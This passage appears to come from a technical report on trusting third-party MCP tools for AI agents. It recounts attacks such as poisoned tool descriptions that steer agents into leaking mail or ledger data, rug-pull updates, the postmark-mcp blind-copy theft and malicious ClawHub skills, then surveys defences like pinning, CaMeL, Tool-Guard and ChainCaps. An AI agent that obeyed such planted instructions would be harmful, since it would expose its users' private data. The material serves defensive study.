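The invoice converter is a remote tool, so the company can't read its code, compare the code with the description or monitor what the program sends to others. Published source code wouldn't solve this, because the company couldn't confirm that the provider's server runs the same version. Ye and colleagues exclude remote tools from their method for this reason. Scanning registry entries doesn't help either. *Exposed by Design* points out that a study of 67,057 entries couldn't observe how any server behaved, because it never contacted one.

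Apart from reading the converter's definition, the company can only call the converter and examine the response. It could send an invented invoice for which it already knows the correct ledger entry, then check the amounts, look for instructions in the result and see whether the server asks for anything unnecessary, such as a bank login. The invoice could also include an email address that the company uses nowhere else. A message to that address would mean that somebody had used or passed on the data, but the provider might have kept a copy even if no message arrived.

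A dishonest provider can also make the converter behave well during a test. Its program might recognise an invented company by a tax number that isn't in any public register, or misbehave only when a customer sends a large invoice. The company testing the converter can make the test harder to recognise by using realistic data, but it can't try every combination of customer, amount and date. Even an honest provider's converter may pass and later fail on an invoice layout that nobody tested. The provider can also replace the program as soon as the test is over.

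## Track record and tools that change after approval

A trial run shows how the converter behaved on a few calls that its provider may have recognised as a test. Its record with other customers could reveal more, but it supports trust in the next call only if the same provider still runs the same program, someone could have noticed if earlier calls went wrong, and the provider still has more to lose than to gain by cheating. A faked rating and a program that changes after approval create the same problem, in that the record doesn't describe the tool the agent is about to call.

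### Why a lasting identity makes good conduct pay

Economists explain good conduct between strangers mainly by the prospect of future business. Suppose the converter's provider earns *h* a month from honest work and values next month's income at a fraction *δ* of this month's. By selling its customers' invoices it could gain *B* once, but it would lose all later income when they found out. Honesty pays as long as

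```
B  <  δh + δ²h + δ³h + …  =  δh / (1 − δ)
```

With *h* = €1,000 and *δ* = 0.99, the future business is worth €99,000, so a provider that expected to be caught would refuse €50,000 for the data.

Now suppose the provider can reopen under a new name and win customers back after *n* months. Cheating then costs it only the income from those months:

```
cost of starting again  =  δh (1 − δⁿ) / (1 − δ)
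```

This is about €11,200 for a year without customers, €990 for a month, and zero if customers trust new names immediately. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) concludes that where names are free, people have good reason to distrust newcomers until they have earned a record, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

A good record can be worth money. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had an established dealer sell matching lots of old postcards under the dealer's usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more under the established name. But unlike those buyers, who could see whether their postcards had arrived, the bookkeeper can't see whether the converter's operator kept a copy of the invoice.

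One party can also pose as many, an attack that Douceur named and analysed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Without a central authority to vouch for identities, a participant can check that others are distinct only by making them all prove at once that they have some resource, such as computing power. An attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as *ρ* participants, rounded down. If the checks happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create as many identities as it likes. A hundred five-star reviews of the converter may therefore come from one party, unless the marketplace can identify its reviewers.

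In trust negotiation, two parties may exchange credentials without ever learning each other's names, so reputation can't always be tied to a name. In *Virtual Fingerprinting as a Foundation for Reputation in Open Systems* (2006), Lee and Winslett proposed attaching it to the credentials instead. Each party derives a fingerprint from the credentials it has seen and can share the fingerprint without revealing what the credentials state. If the converter returned under a new name with the same audit certificate, other companies could connect it to the old complaints. This makes it harder for a provider to escape its record, because a new certificate, unlike a new name, has to come from an issuer. It also makes honest parties easier to track.

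### Stars, downloads and missing reports

Most public servers have hardly any record. In its census of the official registry, *Same Name, Different Server* examined the code of 14,353 servers and found that half had at most one GitHub star. Star counts had almost no correlation with the number of weaknesses a scanner found. Serious findings were most common in the second-lowest tenth of servers by stars, at 18.6%, and least common in the top tenth, at 7.5%, with no steady trend between them.

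After adjusting for the amount and age of the code, the study estimated that the odds of a serious finding were about one-fifth as high for a server with a thousand stars as for a server with none. Popularity may therefore be a useful sign, but all the visible signs together explained little of the variation. Only 56% of the findings that a person checked were real. The scanner also looked mainly for careless code, so the results can't show whether popular providers are more honest.

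Download counts are even weaker evidence because they include downloads by automated builds. Ratings would be more useful if they came from agents that had used the tool, but MCP has no message for reporting a bad outcome to a registry. Even if it did, an agent would often see nothing to report, as happened with the first well-documented malicious MCP server.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 a developer with the username phanpak published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public store of JavaScript code. The package let agents send email through Postmark, an email service. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's public repository. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and had not yet published its MCP server on npm.

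Versions of postmark-mcp up to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field of outgoing emails. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* includes the code of version 1.0.18. An agent using that version wouldn't have noticed the blind copy, because the tool's definition has no blind-copy argument and its result reports only that the email was sent, with the recipient and subject. The server also still gave its version as 1.0.0. Only one of the package's two tools for sending email contained the added line, so Koi's statement that the package copied every email seems too broad for this version.

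The package's fifteen sound updates covered about two days. Snyk lists version 1.0.0 on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) also dates the harmful version to 17 September. Koi presented the case as a betrayal of trust earned over a long period, and warned that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns harmful, but the dates don't support that for this package. The developer did have a longer record with other software, including 31 other npm packages and a GitHub profile that Koi described as full of legitimate projects.

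The extent of the damage is uncertain. Koi estimated that the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, which sells email security, reports 1,643 downloads in total. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies already installed kept running.

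### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The second case involved skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent a task. Users of the OpenClaw agent get them mainly from a marketplace called ClawHub. Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills there and reported 341 as malicious, 335 of them apparently from one campaign, which the company named ClawHavoc. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

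Most of these skills looked professional but told the user to install a "prerequisite" first. On Windows this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus programs couldn't scan. On a Mac it was a script that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. *MalSkillBench* (2026) later found a false prerequisite in 607 (86.3%) of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub. It attributes this lack of variety to a few large campaigns, so a scanner that catches these skills may miss other kinds of malicious skill.

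The security company Antiy extended the investigation in *ClawHavoc*. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The two companies' totals differ, and neither is a count of victims.

ClawHub required only a skill file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill. In the earlier example, a week's wait would cost the provider about €250, far too little to discourage theft. The attackers also gave skills names similar to popular ones and faked a track record by inflating download counts and ratings, so that malicious skills ranked above legitimate ones. An agent that chose the highest-rated skill would have been more likely to pick a malicious one.

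### The gap between check and use

The ClawHavoc skills were harmful from the start, whereas postmark-mcp became harmful after people had begun to use it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) defines a rug pull as a case where a provider maliciously changes a tool's function, data access or required permissions after the user has approved it. Programmers call the general problem a gap between time of check and time of use, because the host checks one thing and later uses another with the same name.

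Besides changing a tool's description, a provider can, according to *MCP-38*, move the server to a different address, alter the program, update a component it depends on, or make a series of small changes that each look harmless.

Changes are common, though most are probably innocent. Among the 8,900 servers with several versions in the registry census, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address. About 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name. The author assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover. Half of the servers that changed did so within a day of their first version, so an approval can be out of date almost immediately.

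In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) examined 89 days of registry records across all servers and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% changed their description. Three-quarters of the servers that Bharti could follow closely never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose description changed next, and none of the new ones. Both studies cover the short text in registry entries. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so a host can detect changes to them only by querying the server.

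### Pinning a definition

The host can detect a changed definition by pinning the approved one with a hash, a short code computed from data. In practice, any change to the data produces a different code.

1. When the company approves the converter, the host puts the whole definition into a standard layout, hashes it, and stores the hash with the server's address.
2. Each time the host fetches the list of tools, it hashes every definition again before the model reads any of them.
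3. If the hash and address match, the model may use the tool.
4. If either differs, or the server offers a new tool, the host withholds the new definition and vets it as if it came from a stranger.

Hashing a tool's definition is the first protection against tool poisoning, ahead of reading it, and the hash has to cover every field. Socket shows code from the AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents, that hashes a tool's description, input schema and title. A host that relied only on this hash could miss a change to the annotations, such as a server newly marking its tool as read-only to avoid confirmation prompts. The code lets the application decide how to respond to a change.

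A host can go further and use a fixed local copy of the tool definitions instead of the server's. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* describes a program that generates this copy, which developers can review like any other code. The model then reads the same text even if the server later changes its definitions. But if an honest provider adds a required argument, calls to that tool will fail until somebody updates the copy.

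If the converter's provider makes ten small changes and the company approves each by comparing it only with the previous version, nobody may notice how much the tool has changed overall. The host should also keep the first approved definition and show the reviewer how each new version differs from it.

### Signed versions and public logs

Pinning tells the host that a definition changed but not who changed it. Bhatt and colleagues propose that providers sign each definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool requires, and issue a new version for every change. Their client first checks the signature and rejects the tool if it is invalid. It then compares the definition with the last one the user approved:

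| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| A tool it has never seen | Asks for approval |
| The same version with the same hash | Continues |
| The same version with a different hash | Reports tampering and asks for approval again |
| A higher version | Asks for approval again |
| A lower version | Warns, then follows the company's policy |

The last row matters because an attacker could offer an old version with a known flaw. The proposal also lets a definition include a hash of the formal description of the program's interface, so that a change to the interface requires a new version. This wouldn't have caught the line added to postmark-mcp, which didn't change the interface. And because the provider writes the definition, a dishonest one could change the program and keep the old hash.

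*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes the usual scheme for signed software, in which a host pins the publisher's key and accepts every later release signed with it. This would stop an outsider from replacing the converter, but not its own provider from adding a harmful line. Pinning the exact release would stop both until somebody reviewed the update, but it would also delay security fixes.

Another remedy is a transparency log, a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from unnoticed. The provider enters the hash of each release, and the host refuses any release that isn't in the log. The log combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole record. The log's operator can prove that a release is among a million entries by supplying only about twenty hashes. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) includes such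 a log as one possible basis for admitting servers, and specifies that admitting a server doesn't authorise all its tools.

A log wouldn't have stopped version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, but it would have kept a permanent record of that version after the developer deleted the package. A log also makes it risky to send one customer a special version, because that version's hash has to appear where researchers can see it, though someone still has to check the log to notice it.

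### What the July 2026 revision provides

None of these remedies is part of MCP. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) notes that a proposal to pin tools by hash was still open on 1 May, and MCP's July changelog doesn't mention hashes or signatures for tool definitions. An individual Internet-Draft on the IETF site covers signing, pinning and detecting rug pulls.

The July revision instead helps honest servers keep their clients up to date, through change notices and a required lifetime for each tool list. The Model Context Protocol specification also forbids a server from varying its list between connections, except according to the caller's authorisation.

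A hostile server can ignore all of this. It can change a definition without sending a notice, and it can set a long lifetime for the list so that the host is slow to discover the change. Nothing enforces the rule against varying the list. A server that requires a login can show a clean definition to an auditor's account and a poisoned one to the bookkeeper's without openly breaking the rule. The revision also asks clients to identify themselves with each request, which could help a server recognise a scanner that follows the recommendation. The host should therefore hash the definition it receives under the company's own login, and not rely on the definition a marketplace's scanner received.

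### What pinning misses

A tool's code can change while its definition stays the same, and hashing the definition won't detect the change. A company that runs the converter itself can pin the program and its dependencies, but it can't do this for a remote tool.

An agent can repeat old tests to check whether a tool has changed. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a trusted tool's responses to a bank of test inputs, then later rerunning a secretly chosen subset and comparing the responses. Over eleven weeks, seven of the 59 tools studied, which came from 16 published servers, began to respond differently although their version numbers stayed the same, three of them after a reinstallation. These changes may not have been malicious, but a hash of the tool's definition wouldn't have revealed them.

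How many tests the company needs depends on how often the changed tool behaves differently. If it does so for a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *m* random tests all miss the change is

```
(1 − p)^m
```

A test on thirty invoices has about a 4% chance of missing a change that affects a tenth of inputs, and about a 74% chance of missing one that affects a hundredth. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced ten tools with altered versions. With exact comparison and at least 64 tests, their method rejected the eight whose changes the test bank could reveal and always accepted the other two. When they added the check to an agent, changed tools affected 9 of 16 tasks, down from 15.

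The method checks only a tool's responses, so it would have accepted the harmful version of postmark-mcp, which returned the same message as the earlier version. Testing that tool would also have meant sending real emails.

Pinning doesn't protect against tools that were malicious from the start. If the company approves a malicious converter, pinning ensures that it keeps using exactly that converter. Pinning would have done nothing against most of the ClawHub skills. Signatures have the same limit, since a signature covers a hidden routine along with the rest of the code.

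**Tools with triggers.** From the start, a tool can contain harmful code or instructions that take effect only under certain conditions, so its hash never changes. Koi found two ClawHub skills for searching a prediction market that worked properly but opened a connection to an attacker whenever someone ran a search. The line that opened the connection was hidden among hundreds of ordinary ones, and a reviewer who checked only what happened during installation would have missed it. A tool's description can also contain a trigger, like the corrupted text in the attack that Zhou and colleagues tested.

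A rarer trigger is more dangerous because the tool builds up a good record before it misbehaves. The converter's provider might behave well until a customer sends an invoice from which it could steal more than its future business is worth. Two years of correctly handled €200 invoices are weak evidence of how it will handle one for €200,000.

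## Limiting what an untrusted tool can do

A converter that misbehaves only on rare invoices could pass every check the company can realistically run, so the company can also limit what it would lose to a hostile converter. A tool that receives one invoice and returns one draft entry can do little damage, even if nobody learns whether its provider is honest.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program can't release it. The paper also recommends basing access on explicit permission, so a program nobody has considered gets no access. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The bookkeeper's agent breaks this principle if it can read the whole mailbox while converting a single invoice.

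### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its permissions on somebody else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, a compiler at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

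Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. The engineers added a command for choosing between the two, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access a certain object. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't pass one on, even if they knew its name.

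*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem by four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. An agent that obeys a poisoned description meets all four. The converter's provider can't read the company's mailbox but the agent can, the provider uses the description to ask the agent to read it, and the agent does. The definition is slightly too broad because it also covers the compiler's harmless updates to its statistics file. The harm at Tymshare came from the compiler using its authority for the user's purpose, just as a steered agent uses the bookkeeper's authority for the provider's purpose.

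*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways agents differ from the older case: their decisions depend on the prompt and partly on chance, their authority may come through a chain of people and services, and the hostile request arrives inside ordinary content. Capabilities can still help if they are narrow. An agent that can open only one invoice, rather than any email, cannot follow an instruction to fetch other messages. But if it can read every email and write to any address, a hostile tool description can still make it send the emails' contents to an attacker.

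### A sandbox confines the code but not the model

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses a piece of code can use. If the converter runs on the company's own machine, a sandbox could give its code access to one invoice and no network connection for uploading it.

But the model still receives the converter's description in the normal reply to `tools/list`, and the model acts outside the sandbox, with the agent's permissions. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes an experiment with a client connected to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose messages from the WhatsApp server without the user's approval. Restricting the malicious server's access to files wouldn't have helped, because the trusted server supplied the messages.

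| Problem | Sandbox around the converter | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A local converter's code uploads the invoice | Prevents it | No effect |
| The description makes the agent email out the ledger | No effect | Can prevent it |
| A remote converter's operator keeps the invoice | Not available to the company | Can only reduce what the agent sends |
| The converter returns a wrong amount | No effect | Can restrict what the agent does with it |

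### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, settles the agent's steps before any model reads untrusted content. It builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program in restricted Python.
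2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only a value, such as a name or a date.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the parties allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

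If the bookkeeper also wanted the invoice paid, the plan might be:

```python
invoice = read_attachment("invoice-118")
entry   = convert_invoice(invoice, company_tax_number)
account = ask_quarantined_model("Which account gets the money?", invoice)
schedule_payment(account, entry.total)
```

An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step to this plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) says that untrusted content can affect the run only through the values the plan computes with. One of those values is the account number, so the hidden text could still redirect the payment. A policy can use the tags to prevent this by accepting only account numbers that come from the company's own supplier records.

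Tracking the origin of data is an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a system called ADEPT that tracked the data used to create each file and gave the file the highest classification among them. The tags also have to cover decisions that depend on the tagged data. If a plan pays immediately whenever an invoice is marked urgent, the invoice's author influences the payment even though none of the invoice's text appears in the call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that tags that ignore such branches are not enough for some plans.

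*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that plant false data. Without a defence, 49.1% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL's two-model design reduced this to 25.0%. With its normal tracking, the rate was still 23.1%, because the software dropped the tags when the quarantined model extracted a value. A strict version that also tracked indirect influence stopped every attack. Writing complete policies would be considerably harder for real deployments than for a benchmark.

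This control can also stop an agent from completing harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent completed 49. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't accomplish what the user had asked, and the policies blocked at least 17 harmless tasks. The researchers didn't run the tasks without CaMeL for comparison, and a stronger model would probably write better plans, so the failures can't all be attributed to CaMeL.

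CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a drastic action, and can give the privileged model feedback on what to repair. In a test designed around such rules, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

Neither system solves the problem of a poisoned tool definition. The privileged model needs to know which tools exist before it can plan, and CaMeL treats the system prompt, where tool definitions often go, as trusted. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes another planner that relies on a fixed tool catalogue. To use either approach with a newly discovered converter, the host would have to write the definition itself. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that fixed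 plans also can't handle a task whose steps appear only in untrusted data, such as a supplier's emailed instructions for correcting an invoice.

### Replanning with suspect tools set apart

Shi and colleagues developed Tool-Guard in *Think Twice Before You Act* to stop shadowing, where a poisoned definition of one tool makes the agent misuse another. It sorts the tools into two lists, "influenced" and "others", and starts with every tool in "others".

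1. The agent's model proposes a next step twice, once with only the descriptions in each list. It can also answer that no tool in the list is suitable.
2. If both lists produce a usable call, Tool-Guard picks one by a fixed rule or at random.
3. A language model checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps already taken.
4. A second check looks for arguments, such as a recipient or an account number, that come from neither the request nor an earlier result. Neither check includes the tool descriptions.
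5. If the call passes both checks, the agent executes it. Otherwise, Tool-Guard moves the called tool to the influenced list and the model plans again, with at most three attempts for the same call.

Suppose the converter's description makes the agent propose an email to an unknown address. The call fails, and Tool-Guard moves the email tool to the influenced list, which doesn't mean the tool is malicious. The model can then consider using the email tool without seeing the converter's description, and the converter remains available too.

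On AgentDojo, Tool-Guard reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 10.31% to zero for the original poisoned descriptions, and from 15.45% to 2.06% for those automatically refined to evade it. These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025.

The checks provide most of the security, and the separate lists provide most of the usefulness. With GPT-4o, the full system completed 72.16% of tasks without an attack and 58.76% under attack. With the checks alone, it completed 55.67% and 26.80%, while the attack success rate stayed the same. Even with the full system, an attack can stop the agent from completing its task. In repeated runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks almost never achieved their aim, but they reduced the share of completed tasks from 61.84% to 38.16%.

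Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. An average banking task took almost 15 seconds instead of four. The delay would hardly matter for one invoice, but it could matter for an agent that handles thousands.

The goal of every AgentDojo attack was to misuse legitimate tools, for example to send money or forward emails. A converter that collects the company's emails through its own `notes` argument is harder to catch. The second check looks for values without a known source, so it would miss the stolen emails, which the agent had just read. Only the check against the user's request could stop the call.

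### Permissions that can only shrink

An agent can leak data even if the company permits every call it makes. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, combines it with public figures, summarises the result and emails the summary to a distribution list. Each call is allowed, but the salaries leave the company. The paper calls this permission laundering.

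ChainCaps is a program between the agent and its servers that gives every value a budget, meaning the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool *t* produces a value *y* from the values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the new budget is

```
B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x1) ∩ … ∩ B(xk)
```

where Pass(*t*) is the widest budget that the tool's results may have. SPKI combined delegations in the same way, but here the operation applies to data:

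```
invoice            {screen, ledger, converter}
supplier's emails  {screen}
summary of both    {screen}
```

The agent may show the bookkeeper the summary but can't send it to the converter. Jiang and colleagues prove that an allowed call can send data only to destinations that every source of that data originally permitted, unless somebody has approved an exception. The proof assumes that the budgets are correct and that data movements are visible to the program.

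ChainCaps can't trace which part of a model's context influenced the text it wrote, so it applies the narrowest budget in the context to everything the model writes. Once the agent has read an email that may only go to the screen, nothing the model writes can go to the converter, even if it has no connection with the email. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but harmless scenarios. Resetting the context's budget between tasks reduced this to 20%.

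ChainCaps did better in the main test, which used five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones. Attack success rates fell from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. ChainCaps typically added about a tenth of a millisecond to each call. The attacks that still worked mostly hid data in scripts or passed it through command-line programs, where ChainCaps couldn't track it.

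The results depend heavily on the manifests, files that state what each tool can do and where its results may go. In a separate comparison, manifests written by experts blocked every attack, while naive ones blocked 27.3% of attacks and let the agent complete half of the harmless tasks. A dishonest provider could write a false manifest as easily as a false description, so the company would have to write the converter's manifest itself. ChainCaps can block unknown destinations by looking for keywords in tool names and descriptions, but this causes many false alarms, and a hostile provider could avoid the keywords.

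### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A simpler rule depends on what the agent can do in one session rather than on individual values. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect private data and send them to the attacker. In an example from the Model Context Protocol maintainers, an agent reads a malicious calendar event through a calendar server and then acts on it with a tool that runs code. Neither tool has to be malicious, so the host must assess the whole session.

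The host can record whether the agent has read private data and whether it has read untrusted text. If both are true, the host blocks any call that could send data out, or asks the user first. This rule doesn't require a manifest for each value, but it would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. For example, an agent that answers customers' emails reads private data, reads untrusted text and sends data out in almost every session.

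The invoice task combines untrusted text, private data and outward communication from the start, because the agent reads the converter's definition and sends the invoice to an outsider. A strict ban on combining all three would therefore make the converter unusable. The company could remove outward communication by running the converter locally without a network connection, or remove the untrusted text by writing its own definition. For testing only, it could avoid private data by using an invented invoice. The ban addresses only leaks, because an agent can delete ledger entries on an attacker's instructions without communicating outward.

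### What MCP authorisation limits

MCP's optional authorisation framework can reduce the damage a steered agent does through the company's other servers. Dhamsania (2026) notes in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that the protocol launched without it and that servers from the protocol's first year may still rely on outdated assumptions.

| Revision | Main change | Risk it reduces |
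|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A framework based on the login standard OAuth 2.1 | Clients using a restricted server without permission |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for | A malicious server obtaining a token for another server |
| November 2025 | Clients can request further permissions when needed | Unnecessarily broad permissions at the start |
| July 2026 | Clients must check any issuer named in a login response and keep each issuer's credentials separate | A login code or credential reaching the wrong authorisation server |

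Binding a token to one server matters because the converter's operator sees every token the agent sends to the converter. If the ledger server accepted the same token, the operator could write to the ledger directly, without misleading a model. Every server must therefore reject tokens issued for another server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing a client's token to other services.

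A token can also have scopes, which are permissions such as `files:read`. If the agent's mailbox token only allows reading, a poisoned description can't make the agent send emails through that server. Dhamsania cites Microsoft's advice against granting full mailbox access where read-only access is enough. According to the NSA guidance, users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools blanket access to their code repositories, which allowed a malicious or compromised tool to read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones.

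How narrow the scopes are depends largely on the server. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a client should request the scopes the server specifies or, if it specifies none, all the scopes it lists as supported. If a later call needs more scopes, the client should request a new token that covers both the old and the new ones. Unlike the budgets in ChainCaps, permissions can therefore grow during a session unless the user or the authorisation server refuses.

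The issuer check also has a gap, because authorisation servers should include their name in responses but don't have to. If a server hasn't advertised that it supplies its name, a client may proceed without it. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output are outside the framework and take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. A host that starts the converter this way should keep the mailbox password out of those settings.

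None of these checks can establish why the agent is making a call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices. A message in the inbox requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The finance agent then pays with a valid credential. The payment service can verify who is calling, but not that a stranger's message prompted the call. MCP's security documentation uses the term "confused deputy" for servers that connect clients to outside services under one shared identity, not for models that have read hostile text.

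### Confining the invoice converter

For the invoice converter, the host could combine several of these methods:

1. It keeps the provider's definition away from the agent's model and supplies its own, with one argument for the invoice and one for the tax number.
2. It fills in both arguments from the company's records. It removes the supplier's bank account number, which the ledger entry doesn't need, and leaves out the email that came with the invoice.
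3. It allows this task to contact only the converter's address and refuses requests for further input, such as a bank login.
4. It accepts a date, amounts and an account code in fixed fields, and discards any other text before the agent's model can read it.
5. It saves the result as a draft entry. Nothing the converter returns can change the supplier's record or start a payment.

If the model has to read the provider's text, perhaps because the converter has complicated options, the host should first remove the model's access to the mailbox, the ledger and every other way of sending data. The host can restore that access in a new session that contains neither the provider's text nor anything the model wrote after reading it.

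These restrictions make the converter less useful. The host discards any explanation of why the converter chose an account code, and an unusual invoice may not fit the fixed fields. Somebody also has to write a definition and limits for each new tool, which takes away much of the convenience of finding tools at runtime.

The company still has to send real data, and it can't confine a program on a machine it doesn't control. It can withhold the bank account number, but the converter needs the amounts to calculate tax.

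The converter can also do harm within its permissions, for example by returning the wrong tax code. CaMeL would tag the code as coming from an untrusted source. If the policy kept all such values out of the ledger, the company couldn't use the converter at all, but a policy that allowed them would also allow the wrong code. The host can check that the net amount and the tax add up to the invoice total, but a wrong code with correct amounts would pass. The same mistake could then recur on every invoice until an accountant noticed.

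## Human approval and who is answerable for vetting

If the host can neither verify the converter nor fully confine it, it could ask the bookkeeper for approval. Most specifications fall back on human approval. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that there "always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. It also recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, indicate when the model calls one, and ask the user to confirm operations. The protocol doesn't prescribe how a host should involve its user, and each host has to decide which operations are sensitive enough to need a prompt.

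### What a click on "Allow" covers

The bookkeeper could be approving any of four things:

| What the bookkeeper approves | What the approval covers | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The server | Every tool the provider offers, now or later | The provider adds a tool that asks for bank statements |
| The tool | Every call to `convert_invoice` | A later call includes the company's emails |
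| The definition | The exact text the host received | The provider changes the program behind it |
| A single call | One set of arguments | The prompt hides some of them, or the provider keeps the invoice |

According to the NSA, many MCP applications ask users to consent to account access and then to confirm actions, but some can't record these approvals. A server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new prompt. In the WhatsApp experiment, the malicious server supplied a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use, and approval of the server would have covered both instructions.

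Approving each call separately avoids some of these problems, but it requires many more prompts, and people may stop reading them.

### Android permissions and browser warnings

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory in 2011. Only 17% of each group paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

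A fifth of the laboratory participants knew about the permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. This works for a popular app, but the bookkeeper may be the first customer to see a prompt about the converter, with no reviews to consult.

People take some warnings more seriously than others. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded over 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past only 9–23% of warnings about malware and phishing sites. They continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings about faulty security certificates, but 70.2% of Chrome's. Repetition may explain some of that difference, since Firefox remembered a user's exception by default and Chrome showed the warning every time.

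The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, so users had good reason to heed them. A host that requires approval for every tool call mostly interrupts people for harmless ones, and the prompt for a dangerous converter would look much like the rest. Akhawe and Felt also found evidence that users paid less attention to warnings they saw more often.

### How people approve agents' actions

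Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to refuse, though they may have reasons other than safety.

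An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

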